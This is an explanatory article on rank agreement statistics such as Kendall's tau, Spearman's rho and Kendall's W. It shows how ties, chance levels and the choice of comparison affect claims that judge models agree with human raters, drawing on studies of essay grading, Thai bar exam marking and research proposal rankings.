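# Rank agreement statistics and what they show about whether AI models share people's judgements

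## How agreement between two rankings is measured

Rank agreement statistics measure how closely two or more orderings of the same things match. The psychologist Charles Spearman described one of the best known in 1904. The statistician Maurice Kendall published another in 1938, although G. T. Fechner and others had discussed the same idea around 1900, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric*. Researchers now use both statistics to compare people with AI systems. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can mark essays or pick the better of two answers in place of a person, and is then called a judge model. To test whether its judgements resemble human ones, researchers have people and the model order the same things and compute how closely the orders match.

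Suppose a person and a model each rank four chatbot answers to the same question from best to worst. The model's order is A, B, C, D, and the person's is B, A, C, D. Most people would call these rankings close, because they differ only in the order of A and B. Their agreement is 83%, 0.67 or 0.80, depending on which of the usual statistics a researcher picks.

### Pairs, tau and rho

The person and the model are the raters, and the four answers are the items. An item's rank is its position in a rater's list, so A has rank 1 for the model and rank 2 for the person. Two items are tied when a rater gives them the same rank. Neither list above has any ties.

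Four items make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. In general, n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item ahead, and discordant if they put different items ahead. The model and the person disagree about AB and agree about the other five. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way, in this case 5/6, or 83%.

Kendall's tau subtracts the discordant pairs from the concordant ones before it divides:

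tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly opposite rankings have a tau of −1. Tau is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of items is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant.

Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so one number gives the other:

pairwise agreement = (1 + tau) / 2

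Two unrelated rankings agree on half their pairs on average, which is a tau of 0. Agreement of 60% is therefore a tau of only 0.2, a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement of 75% is a tau of 0.5, and 90% is a tau of 0.8.

Spearman's rho works with positions instead of pairs. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient (Pearson's) computed on the ranks. When there are no ties, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman rho metric* shows, it simplifies to

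rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of an item. A and B each move by one place and the other answers stay put, so the squared differences add up to 2, and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

Rho squares the differences in rank, so one large difference lowers it more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose the model's order is A, B, C, D. If the person had answered B, A, D, C, the top two answers would be swapped, and so would the bottom two. If the person had answered B, C, A, D, the model's first choice would drop to third. Both orders have two discordant pairs and a tau of 0.33, but rho is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Both coefficients treat disagreements the same wherever they fall in the list, so swapping the bottom two answers lowers them as much as swapping the top two. Rank-biased overlap, a measure from search engine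 research, gives the top of the list more weight, and Kendall's W extends the comparison to several raters at once.

Rho usually lies further from zero than tau for the same data, so a rho of 0.3 in one paper does not show closer agreement than a tau of 0.2 in another. An ordinary correlation must also be reduced before it is compared with tau. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the expected tau is (2/π) × arcsin(r), a formula given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*. A correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to a tau of 0.33, so the two raters order one pair in three differently. Some papers report several measures, so readers don't have to convert between them. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, defines rho, pairwise accuracy and a form of tau, and uses all three to compare rankings.

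### What luck alone produces

Whether a tau of 0.67 is evidence of shared judgement depends on how often a person would score at least that high without reading the answers. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, approached this problem by correlating one ranking with all possible rankings. Four items have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, few enough to write out. The table keeps the model's order at A, B, C, D and groups the person's possible orders by the number of discordant pairs.

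| Discordant pairs | Person's order | Number of orders | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ABCD | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | BACD, ACBD, ABDC | 3 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 2 | BADC, ADBC, ACDB, BCAD, CABD | 5 | 0.33 | 0.4 or 0.6 |
| 3 | ADCB, CBAD, BDAC, CADB, BCDA, DABC | 6 | 0.00 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 4 | CDAB, CBDA, BDCA, DACB, DBAC | 5 | −0.33 | −0.4 or −0.6 |
| 5 | DCAB, DBCA, CDBA | 3 | −0.67 | −0.8 |
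| 6 | DCBA | 1 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

If the person orders the answers at random, all 24 orders are equally likely. One matches the model perfectly (4%), and four have a tau of at least 0.67 (17%), so a random order does at least as well as the person in the example about one time in six. The chance level of each statistic is its average over all 24 orders, which is zero for tau and rho and 50% for pairwise agreement.

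The numbers of orders in the table (1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3, 1) belong to a family called the Mahonian numbers, which OEIS's *Table by antidiagonals of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, a page in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, sets out for longer lists too. Longer lists have far too many orders to write out: ten items have more than 3.6 million. For those, the standard deviation of tau under chance, meaning the typical distance of a lucky or unlucky result from zero, is enough for most purposes:

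standard deviation of tau = √( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

Valz and McLeod's *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ* replaces Kendall's long derivation with a short one. It builds a random order by inserting the items one at a time in the model's order, starting with its top-ranked item. The k-th item has k equally likely places to go, so it goes ahead of between 0 and k − 1 of the items already there, and each item it goes ahead of creates one discordant pair. The insertions are independent, so the variances of these counts add. A number drawn evenly from 0 to k − 1 has variance (k² − 1)/12. The sum over all n items is n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72, and rescaling from a count of pairs to tau gives the formula above.

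MathWorld gives the variance of rho as 1/(n − 1). The next table applies this formula and the previous one to three list lengths (author's calculation, for lists without ties).

| Items | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau | Same, in points of pairwise agreement | Standard deviation of rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 25 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.14 |

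With four items, a single tau is almost uninformative, so researchers collect many short lists and average the results. If 100 people each rank four answers to a different question, and the lists are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the average tau falls to about 0.05 (author's calculation), and an average of 0.2 is four standard deviations above zero. The lists must be independent because if all 100 people rank the same four answers and mostly agree among themselves, the model has in effect been tested only once, and a random order would come close to their shared order one time in six.

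### Significance and strength

A p-value, calculated from the chance distribution, is the probability that unrelated rankings would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In a two-sided test, "extreme" includes strong disagreement as well as strong agreement. With four items, even a perfect match is therefore not significant, because the matching order and its exact opposite are 2 of the 24 possible orders, which gives a p-value of 0.083. With ten items, agreement is significant only if at least 34 of the 45 pairs are concordant (a tau of 0.51). The tau required falls to about 0.19 with 50 items and 0.04 with 1,000 (author's calculations, without ties).

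That last figure corresponds to agreement on 52% of pairs. With a list that long, a researcher could correctly report a result that would be very unlikely by chance, even though the model orders nearly half of all pairs the other way. SciPy's *Kendall’s tau test*, a guide to statistical software that many researchers use, warns that small p-values are not evidence for a large effect. *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017), the American Statistical Association's guidance on p-values, includes the same point among its principles. The reverse mistake is to treat a non-significant tau from a short list as evidence that two raters disagree. It is just as common, I suspect because it looks cautious, but a short list is unlikely to produce a significant tau even if the raters mostly agree.

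Scoring above chance is also weak evidence that a model shares people's judgements. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a program that ranks answers only by length will score well above chance. A better baseline is human-human agreement, which is how closely people's rankings of the same items match each other, measured with the same statistic.

### What ties do to the numbers

Raters often judge two items equally good. Suppose the person ties A and B for first, followed by C and then D, while the model still ranks them A, B, C, D. Five pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and the pair A and B is tied in the person's ranking. Subtracting the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant pairs and dividing by all six pairs gives 0.83. This version of tau is called tau-a.

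Kendall returned to the problem in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (1945), and the version most researchers now use is tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂) )

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second. In the example, tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91. Tau-b can reach 1 only if both raters tie exactly the same pairs, so a model that ranks everything without ties can score at most 0.91 against this person. A low tau-b may partly reflect such a difference in ties, for instance when people use a five-point scale and the model uses a hundred-point one.

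When a paper reports "Kendall's tau" without naming the variant, the value is often tau-b, because SciPy's *kendalltau* returns it by default. The same function computes exact p-values only for data without ties. For short lists with ties, SciPy's guide recommends a permutation test, which recomputes the statistic for every possible pairing, much as in the table of 24 orders.

Pairwise agreement is even more sensitive to how ties are treated. In the example it is 100% if the researcher drops the tied pair, 92% if the tie counts as half a match, and 83% if it counts as a miss. The earlier conversion between tau and pairwise agreement still holds if ties count as half a match, provided it uses tau-a. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of how rankings of AI systems depend on the judge model, gives half a win to each side of a tie and compares the judge's ranking with the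 human one using tau-b and rho.

*MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, shows how much the treatment of ties can change an agreement figure. Two of its judge models gave the same verdict in 66% of comparisons when "tie" counted as a verdict, and in 82% when comparisons that either judge had called a tie were left out. Part of the increase comes from chance, since two judges guessing evenly agree a third of the time with three possible verdicts and half the time with two. A gap remains after rescaling so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, with figures of 0.49 and 0.64 (author's calculation, assuming equally frequent verdicts). The human agreement figure the study uses for comparison, from Zheng and colleagues (2023), also rises, from 63% with ties to 81% without. Comparing a model's figure without ties to the human figure with ties would make the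 model look far better than people only because the two figures treat ties differently.

A more lenient rule counts a tie as correct. This is risky because a judge that gave every answer 9 out of 10 would score 100%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that judge models that score one answer at a time give high scores to nearly everything, so ties are frequent and agreement is much higher under the lenient rule than under the strict one.

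### The same order, different scores

Tau and rho depend only on the order of the scores, so neither changes if a rater's scores change but their order doesn't. If the person gives the four answers 9, 8, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the model gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, both coefficients are 1, even though the person rated two of the answers as excellent and the model rated all four as poor. This difference hardly matters when choosing the best answer, but it is central to deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

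*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measured both rank agreement and average bias for two small judge models. LLaMA-3-8B had a rho of 0.26 with the average human score and rated the answers 23 points too high on average; Qwen2.5-7B had a rho of 0.30 and was about 10 points too high. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would remove its average bias without changing rho. If the scores were roughly normal, these rhos would correspond to about 59% and 60% pairwise agreement (author's calculation, ignoring ties), so the models' agreement with people on order was weak too. The two models agreed more with each other (rho 0.48) than either did with people, which is a reason not to treat agreement between judge models as a substitute for human data.

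In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models in two steps, first for correlation with human scores and then for agreement with them. The models scored 1,994 answers that three experts had also scored, and 36 models passed the first step because their scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the experts' average. For those 36, Han and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same score, corrected for chance, and 27 passed. They explain the need for both steps with a hypothetical judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

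### One person, the average, or the spread

The comparisons so far have been between a model and a single person. Most studies include many people, so "agreement with people" can mean that the model matches one person, matches the group's average, or reproduces the spread of views within the group.

An example with three imaginary people shows how much tau can depend on which rankings are compared. They rank the four chatbot answers B, A, C, D; then A, C, B, D; then A, B, D, C. Any two of them have a tau of 0.33. Averaging their ranks, one of several ways to build a consensus ranking, gives A, B, C, D, an order that none of the three chose. The model's order is also A, B, C, D, so its tau with the average is 1. Its tau with each person is 0.67, twice the tau between any two people.

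An average is easier to match than one person's ratings because individual quirks partly cancel out in it. The common practice of comparing a model's agreement with the average to people's agreement with one another is therefore unfair. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nine students' readability ratings of 124 pieces of computer code. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The model Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the median of the nine ratings, while the students scored 0.23 among themselves, so the model appears to agree better than the students do.

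The model had been compared with the students' median, but the students had been compared with each other, so He and colleagues also compared each student with the median of the other eight. This raised the human figure to 0.40. People also scored higher when the comparison was between individuals, with an average agreement of 0.18 between two students and 0.11 between the model and a student. With only 124 items, neither gap is statistically significant, so the data do not establish that the model is worse than a student, but they do remove the apparent evidence that it is better.

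Measuring the spread of people's answers requires different tools. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on human disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. It had two tasks, predicting what a particular person would answer and predicting the distribution of answers. In one of their examples, four people rated how far two questions about seeing aliens meant the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which is mildly positive, although nobody gave a mildly positive rating.

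A correlation computed on averages cannot show whether a model reproduces the variation in people's answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which tests whether models can replicate a consumer survey, includes an artificial predictor that gives every respondent in each of 12 conditions the exact human average for that condition. Its correlation with the human averages is 1.0 by construction. Real models can also show too little variation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which compares the actions that models and people recommend in everyday situations, found that the gap between the two distributions was largest where people were most divided. When people were evenly split, many models came close to the maximum gap of 50 points, partly because their recommendations varied so little.

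Results also depend on what the prompt asks for. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models predicted individual survey answers no better than simple statistical baselines, and usually worse, but reproduced the group's distribution reasonably well. They reproduced it much more accurately when the prompt asked for the whole distribution than when it asked for a single answer. A model may therefore be able to describe a disagreement among people that would never appear in its own answers sampled one at a time.

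## Essay grading: reading Kendall's W when raters hardly agree

Exam boards often have several people mark the same essays, and researchers who test judge models often run several models, or one model several times. Tau and rho compare only two rankings at a time, but Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance, measures agreement across the whole group with one figure. Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced it in *The Problem of m Rankings* (1939). W runs from 0 to 1, but the value expected by chance is above zero and falls as the number of raters grows. A W of 0.42 from three raters is not far above chance, while the same figure from thirty raters is clear evidence of agreement.

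### From rank sums to W

The three imaginary people from the earlier example ranked four chatbot answers. The table shows the rank each person gave each answer, with totals in the last row.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second person | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Third person | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

If all three had agreed, the rank sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12. The more their preferences cancel out, the closer the sums come to their average of 7.5. W is the spread of the actual sums divided by the spread under perfect agreement. The squared distances from 7.5 add up to 29 for the actual sums and to 45 for perfect agreement, so W is 29/45, or 0.64.

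For m raters and n items without ties, the general formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their average. Perfect agreement gives an S of m²(n³ − n)/12, which is where the 45 comes from.

### Unrelated raters do not score zero

If m people rank n items at random, each person's rank for an item is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n, with a variance of (n² − 1)/12. The sum of m independent ranks has m times that variance. Over all n items, S therefore averages m(n³ − n)/12. Dividing this by the value of S under perfect agreement, m²(n³ − n)/12, gives an average W of 1/m.

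Raters whose rankings are unrelated have an average W of 0.50 if there are two raters, 0.33 if there are three and 0.10 if there are ten, however many items they rank. The average is above zero because a few random ranks seldom cancel out exactly, so some items end up with higher totals than others.

A simple conversion removes this dependence on the number of raters. If a researcher computes rho for every pair of raters and averages the results, then

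mean rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

In the example, the three pairs have rhos of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.47, the same figure the formula gives. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, points out that with two raters a rho of 0 corresponds to a W of 0.5. A W of 0 means that two raters' rankings are exact opposites or, in a larger group, that the preferences cancel out completely, as they can when two camps hold opposite views.

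Guides to Kendall's W often miss that its average is above zero even when judges' tastes are unrelated. Real Statistics, a website on statistics in Excel, works through an example in which seven judges rank eight films with a W of 0.635. It correctly converts this to a mean rho of 0.574, but it describes the hypothesis under test as W = 0, when seven judges with unrelated tastes would produce an average W of 0.14.

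The verbal labels researchers use for agreement figures have the same problem. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known set in 1977: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40 and "moderate" up to 0.60. They designed it for kappa, whose chance level is 0. The average W for two people ranking at random falls in the "moderate" range, and for three people it falls in the "fair" range. A W of 0.42 counts as "moderate", but it corresponds to a mean rho of −0.16 for two raters, 0.13 for three and 0.40 for thirty (author's calculation). I can see no way to repair the labels for W, since any fixed cut-offs would ignore the number of raters, so it is simpler to convert W to mean rho first.

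### How a tiny W becomes significant

Three people ordering four answers at random would reach a W of at least 0.64 in 85 of the 576 equally likely cases, or 15% (author's calculation, holding one person's order fixed). For larger groups, researchers usually rely on the Friedman test, named after the economist Milton Friedman. It multiplies W by m(n − 1) and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom:

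chi-square = m(n − 1)W

The test statistic multiplies W by the number of raters, m, so the more raters there are, the smaller W can be and still be significant. The table is for ten items tested at the 0.05 level (author's calculations, assuming no ties).

| Raters | Average W by chance | Smallest significant W | Mean rho at that W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
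| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With a hundred raters, a result can be significant even if pairs of raters agree almost no more than they would by chance. In an example from ecology, Legendre treats 35 species of mite as raters and 70 soil samples as the items, ranked by how common each species was in them. W was 0.069 and the p-value was 0.0001, the lowest that a test with 9,999 random shuffles can produce. The mean rho between pairs of species was only 0.04 (author's calculation). Legendre notes that the result shows only that at least some of the species agree with some of the others.

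In Legendre's simulations, the chi-square test was too strict whenever there were fewer than 20 raters, so it missed real agreement more often than a permutation test did.

### Five models mark 67 Italian essays

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, used W to check whether models mark consistently. Students on a master's course in psychology at an Italian university had written 67 essays proposing projects to improve mental well-being. Teachers had marked the essays for coherence (out of 10), originality (8), pertinence (6) and feasibility (6). Five models that have since been superseded (Claude 3.5, DeepSeek v2, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 24B) then marked every essay three times with the same instructions.

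Gaggioli and colleagues computed W across the three gradings for each model and criterion. They found values from 0.00 to 0.42, with the highest for the total marks of Claude and Mistral, and concluded that no model was highly consistent.

That reading depends on what counts as a rater. If the three gradings are the raters and the essays are the items, a low W means that the model ordered the essays differently each time. If someone entered the table the other way round, with the 67 essays as the raters and the three gradings as the items, a low W would mean that no grading was consistently more generous than another, which would be a sign of stability.

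The study lists three repetitions and 67 essays, and its p-values show that the repeated gradings were the raters and the essays were the items. With three raters and 67 items, a W of 0.42 gives a chi-square of 83 on 66 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.07. The reported values, 0.066 and 0.086, match this within rounding. With 67 raters and three items, the same W would give a p-value below one in a billion (author's calculations). For three raters, the chance level of W is 0.33, and a W of 0.42 corresponds to a mean rho of only 0.13.

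### Why most of the values fall below chance

Eighteen of the 25 values are below 0.33. DeepSeek's coherence marks have a W of 0.09, which would mean a mean rho of −0.37 between gradings. There is no obvious reason for a model's rankings to be negatively correlated with each other when it marks the same essays with the same instructions.

Ties are a much better explanation. Raters who give many essays the same mark cannot produce widely spread rank sums, so the basic formula can't reach 1 even if they agree completely. The corrected formula lowers the denominator to match:

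W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − m × sum of (t³ − t))

where t is the number of items in a tied group and the sum covers every tied group of every rater. Software differs in whether it applies this correction. Gamer, in *Kendall's coefficient of concordance W*, documents a function for the statistical language R that leaves it out by default, although the same page advises using it when raters did not truly rank the items. R Documentation's *Kendall's W with bootstrapped confidence interval* describes another function that includes it by default.

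Gaggioli and colleagues report a W of 0.00 in four cases, all from models that repeated their marks perfectly. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every essay 6 out of 6 for pertinence, and Mistral's feasibility marks averaged exactly 5 for every essay. If all the marks are equal, the basic formula gives 0, while the one corrected for ties divides zero by zero and has no value. The researchers worked in R and do not state which formula they used, but the zeros suggest that they left the correction out.

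The effect is large even when the marks vary a little. A model that gave 60 essays a 6 and the same seven essays a 5 in all three gradings would have an uncorrected W of 0.28, below the supposed chance level. Claude's feasibility marks averaged 5.97 out of 6, so it took off about two points per grading across all 67 essays. If it had taken one point off the same two essays every time, W would have been only about 0.09 (author's calculations), compared with the reported value of 0.04.

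The figures for total marks are more informative because totals vary more, though ties lower them too. Claude's totals, averaged over the three gradings, lay between 28 and 30. If each grading had split the essays evenly between 28, 29 and 30, correcting for ties would raise W from 0.42 to 0.47 and the mean rho from 0.13 to 0.21 (author's calculation). The chi-square test is also too strict with only three raters. The models' order was probably somewhat more repeatable than reported in the study, but nothing suggests it was highly repeatable.

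This also helps explain why the study describes the models' internal consistency as high in its introduction but their reliability as weak in its abstract. The marks changed little between gradings because they were bunched near the top of the scale, but the order of the essays within that narrow band was much less stable.

Ties also distort the comparison between models. With five models as raters, W was 0.32 for total marks, 0.29 for both coherence and originality, 0.08 for feasibility and 0.07 for pertinence. Gaggioli and colleagues conclude that models converge moderately on the structure of an essay and diverge on criteria that need knowledge of the context. But the chance level is 0.20, so even a W of 0.32 corresponds to a mean rho of only 0.15. The low W for pertinence is not evidence that the models understood it in different ways, because three of the five gave everyone the same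 mark. With those ties, the uncorrected W could not have exceeded 0.16 even if the other two models had agreed perfectly (author's calculation).

### Comparing the models with the teachers

Gaggioli and colleagues used weighted kappa to compare the models with the teachers. It gives partial credit for near misses, whereas Cohen's kappa counts only exact matches. The quadratic version, which the study used, divides the average squared gap between two raters' marks by the average squared gap expected if the same marks were assigned to the essays at random, then subtracts the result from 1. It is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when agreement is at chance level.

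The five kappas ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. Rank correlations with the teachers' marks were hardly better. Of the 21 that the study could calculate, one was statistically significant (Claude on originality, rho = 0.27). If the marks were unrelated, 21 tests would still produce about one significant result by chance.

DeepSeek had the smallest average error, at 1.67 points out of 30, but this is weak evidence that it judged the essays well. Its root mean square error, which weights large misses more heavily, was 2.39. Giving every essay 27 without reading it would have produced a lower one, 2.27 (author's calculation from the teachers' average and standard deviation).

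These results are good evidence that the models did not reproduce this set of marks, but much weaker evidence that they judged worse than a second teacher would have. Two teachers assessed the essays, but nobody recorded who gave which mark, so we don't know how closely the teachers agreed with each other. Their marks were also bunched, with an average of 26.3 out of 30, and two careful people might well rank such similar essays differently. The results are also unusually poor compared with those in a review that Gaggioli and colleagues cite, where most studies found good or excellent agreement between models and people.

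### Three examiners and three contested answers

A study of the Thai bar exam has separate marks from each examiner. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three certified examiners (A, B and C) and three models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) marked the same 15 essay answers out of 10. All six used the same question, official grading rules and reference answer.

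The study's main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement between marks in general:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Disagreement between marks on a numerical scale is usually measured by their average squared difference. This was 5.97 for two examiners' marks on the same answer and 9.31 for any two of the 45 marks, regardless of answer. Alpha is therefore 1 − 5.97/9.31, or 0.36 (author's calculation, matching the reported figure). Alpha for the three models was 0.77.

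Three answers account for 72% of the examiners' observed disagreement (author's calculation). All three reached the right conclusion on a question about company directors but did not cite the section of the Thai code that is decisive in the reference answer. The grading rules give 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but don't specify a score for an answer with this omission. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2. Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8, and the models gave them between 5.5 and 7.

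The next table shows the results without them. The alphas come from the study, and the author calculated the other figures from the published marks, correcting for ties.

| | Examiners, all 15 | Models, all 15 | Examiners, other 12 | Models, other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Kendall's W | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mean rho | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

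On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed about as well as the models did. On the full set, the models' alpha is more than twice the examiners', but their W is only a fifth higher. This is partly because W has a chance level of 0.33. The rest of the difference arises because alpha uses the marks themselves, so a 1 against a 7 lowers it a lot, while W reflects only that A ranked those answers near the bottom.

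The marks from examiners A and B have an ordinary correlation of 0.61 but a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.38 (author's calculation), because A marked 1.7 points lower on average and spread the marks more widely. The study's own weighted kappas average 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between models.

The sample is small, with fifteen answers from only five candidates. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the interval for the gap between the two groups runs from 0.03 to 0.76. One of the five candidates was Claude 4.6 Opus, whose exam answers the researchers mixed in with the students', so Claude marked some of its own work.

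### Do more models bring in more points of view?

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then widened the panel to 26 models from several companies, large and small. Twenty-two models gave the three contested answers an average of 5 or more, in or near the range of B and C, and three more averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, averaging 2.3, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5, so no model consistently marked these answers as A did.

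The grouping is rougher than these counts suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 falls in the middle group with an average of 4.83, but it gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average does not reflect a middle view of any answer. GPT-5.4 Mini belongs to the majority group because it gave the contested answers high marks, but its marks over the whole set correlate negatively with B's (−0.21). The 22 models in that group have an alpha of 0.56, well below the 0.77 of the original three. The study calls agreement on the other 12 answers universal, which is too strong because one model's marks for them average 4.7 and another's average 7.4.

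The absence of A's reading is still striking, since A was a qualified examiner applying the official rules. It is less clear that the models sided with the profession's majority view, because that majority is two people. A larger panel might have split evenly, or A might have been a rare exception.

### From agreement among models to agreement with people

The two studies let us compare the three kinds of agreement directly. The essay figures use total marks. The author calculated the averages, except for the Thai figures for two models and two people, which come from the study.

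| Mean rho between | Italian essays, five models | Thai bar answers, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| A model and a person | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Two people | unknown | 0.52 |

In both studies, the models agreed more with each other than with people. On the Italian essays, the models' marks had a little in common, none of which was reflected in the teachers' marks. On the Thai answers, a model agreed with an examiner slightly more than two examiners agreed with each other, mainly because examiner A's marks on the contested answers lowered A's agreement with every other examiner.

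Agreement among models sets an upper limit on their agreement with people, because rankings that differ greatly from one another cannot all be close to the same human ranking. The models' average rho with any other ranking can be at most the square root of their W (author's calculation). For the Italian essays, the mean rho of 0.20 corresponds to a W of 0.36, so the limit is 0.60. For the Thai answers, the limit is 0.91.

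A high W sets no matching lower limit on the models' rho with a teacher. Five models that all ranked essays by length would have a W of 1, but their rho with a teacher could be high, zero or negative. Similarly, 22 models with similar marks are not 22 independent judgements, because they may have been trained on much of the same text, and in the Thai study they were also given the same reference answer. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld that answer from the original three models, alpha among them fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

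How researchers choose judge models can narrow the range of views further. If they choose the models that agree best with the average of a human panel, they will tend to favour models that share the majority's reading when a question divides the panel. Those models may then agree closely with one another, and a reader could not tell from their W or alpha that a certified examiner had scored the same answer 1 out of 10.

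## Research proposals: scores close to a coin toss

The Thai examiners disagreed over three essays even with official grading rules and a reference answer, and researchers choosing between project ideas have neither. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether language models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals were in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Other researchers picked it in about 77%.

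### How the researchers scored the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. It started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship, inferred the questions that might have prompted them, and answered those questions with new ideas. After several rounds of selection, 45 questions remained, each with three proposals of about 250 words.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored alone and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their scores. Then they split into two pairs to discuss disagreements and revise their scores. The two pairs did not discuss the question with each other, so Baig and colleagues could use each pair to check the other. The table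 shows how often a researcher's preference matched that of a researcher in the other pair, excluding ties.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 328 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 285 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 58 |
| Same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |

Before any filtering, the experts agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement. It was clearly above chance only among experts who had discussed the question and still felt strongly confident.

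### Selecting pairs that people agree on

Baig and colleagues wanted a test with reliable answers, so they used only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They treated the researcher's preference in each pair as the correct answer.

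If the ten researchers shared the work evenly, each scored 54 proposals, which gives 1,431 possible pairs per researcher and about 14,000 in total. The benchmark contains fewer than 1% of these pairs (author's calculation). Nearly three quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so the scores in most pairs were too close for the pair to qualify.

Filtering the pairs is sensible, since a model can't learn much from being scored against noise, but it removes almost all the close calls on which researchers differ most. The 77% and 60% figures therefore don't measure how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general, or how often Fable 5 would agree with one of them about an ordinary pair. On unfiltered pairs, a model that guessed would have come within a few points of the human figure.

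The filters also kept answers from only six of the ten researchers, and two of those six supplied 65 of the 92. The other four supplied none, mostly because they seldom or never reported strong confidence after discussion. A model that shared a less confident researcher's taste would not score higher for it.

### Two figures for human agreement

Most of the 92 pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often nobody in the opposing pairs of researchers had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore simulated a second opinion. For each proposal, they randomly picked the score of one of the two researchers who had rated it without discussing it with the first researcher, and treated the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. In the 85 pairs that did not tie, the simulated preference matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time.

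The method can show disagreement where there is none. Suppose two researchers would both prefer proposal P to proposal Q, but one marks harshly and gives P a 2, while the other marks generously and gives Q a 3. Comparing these two scores makes Q the winner. Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low for this reason. Using only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the 92.

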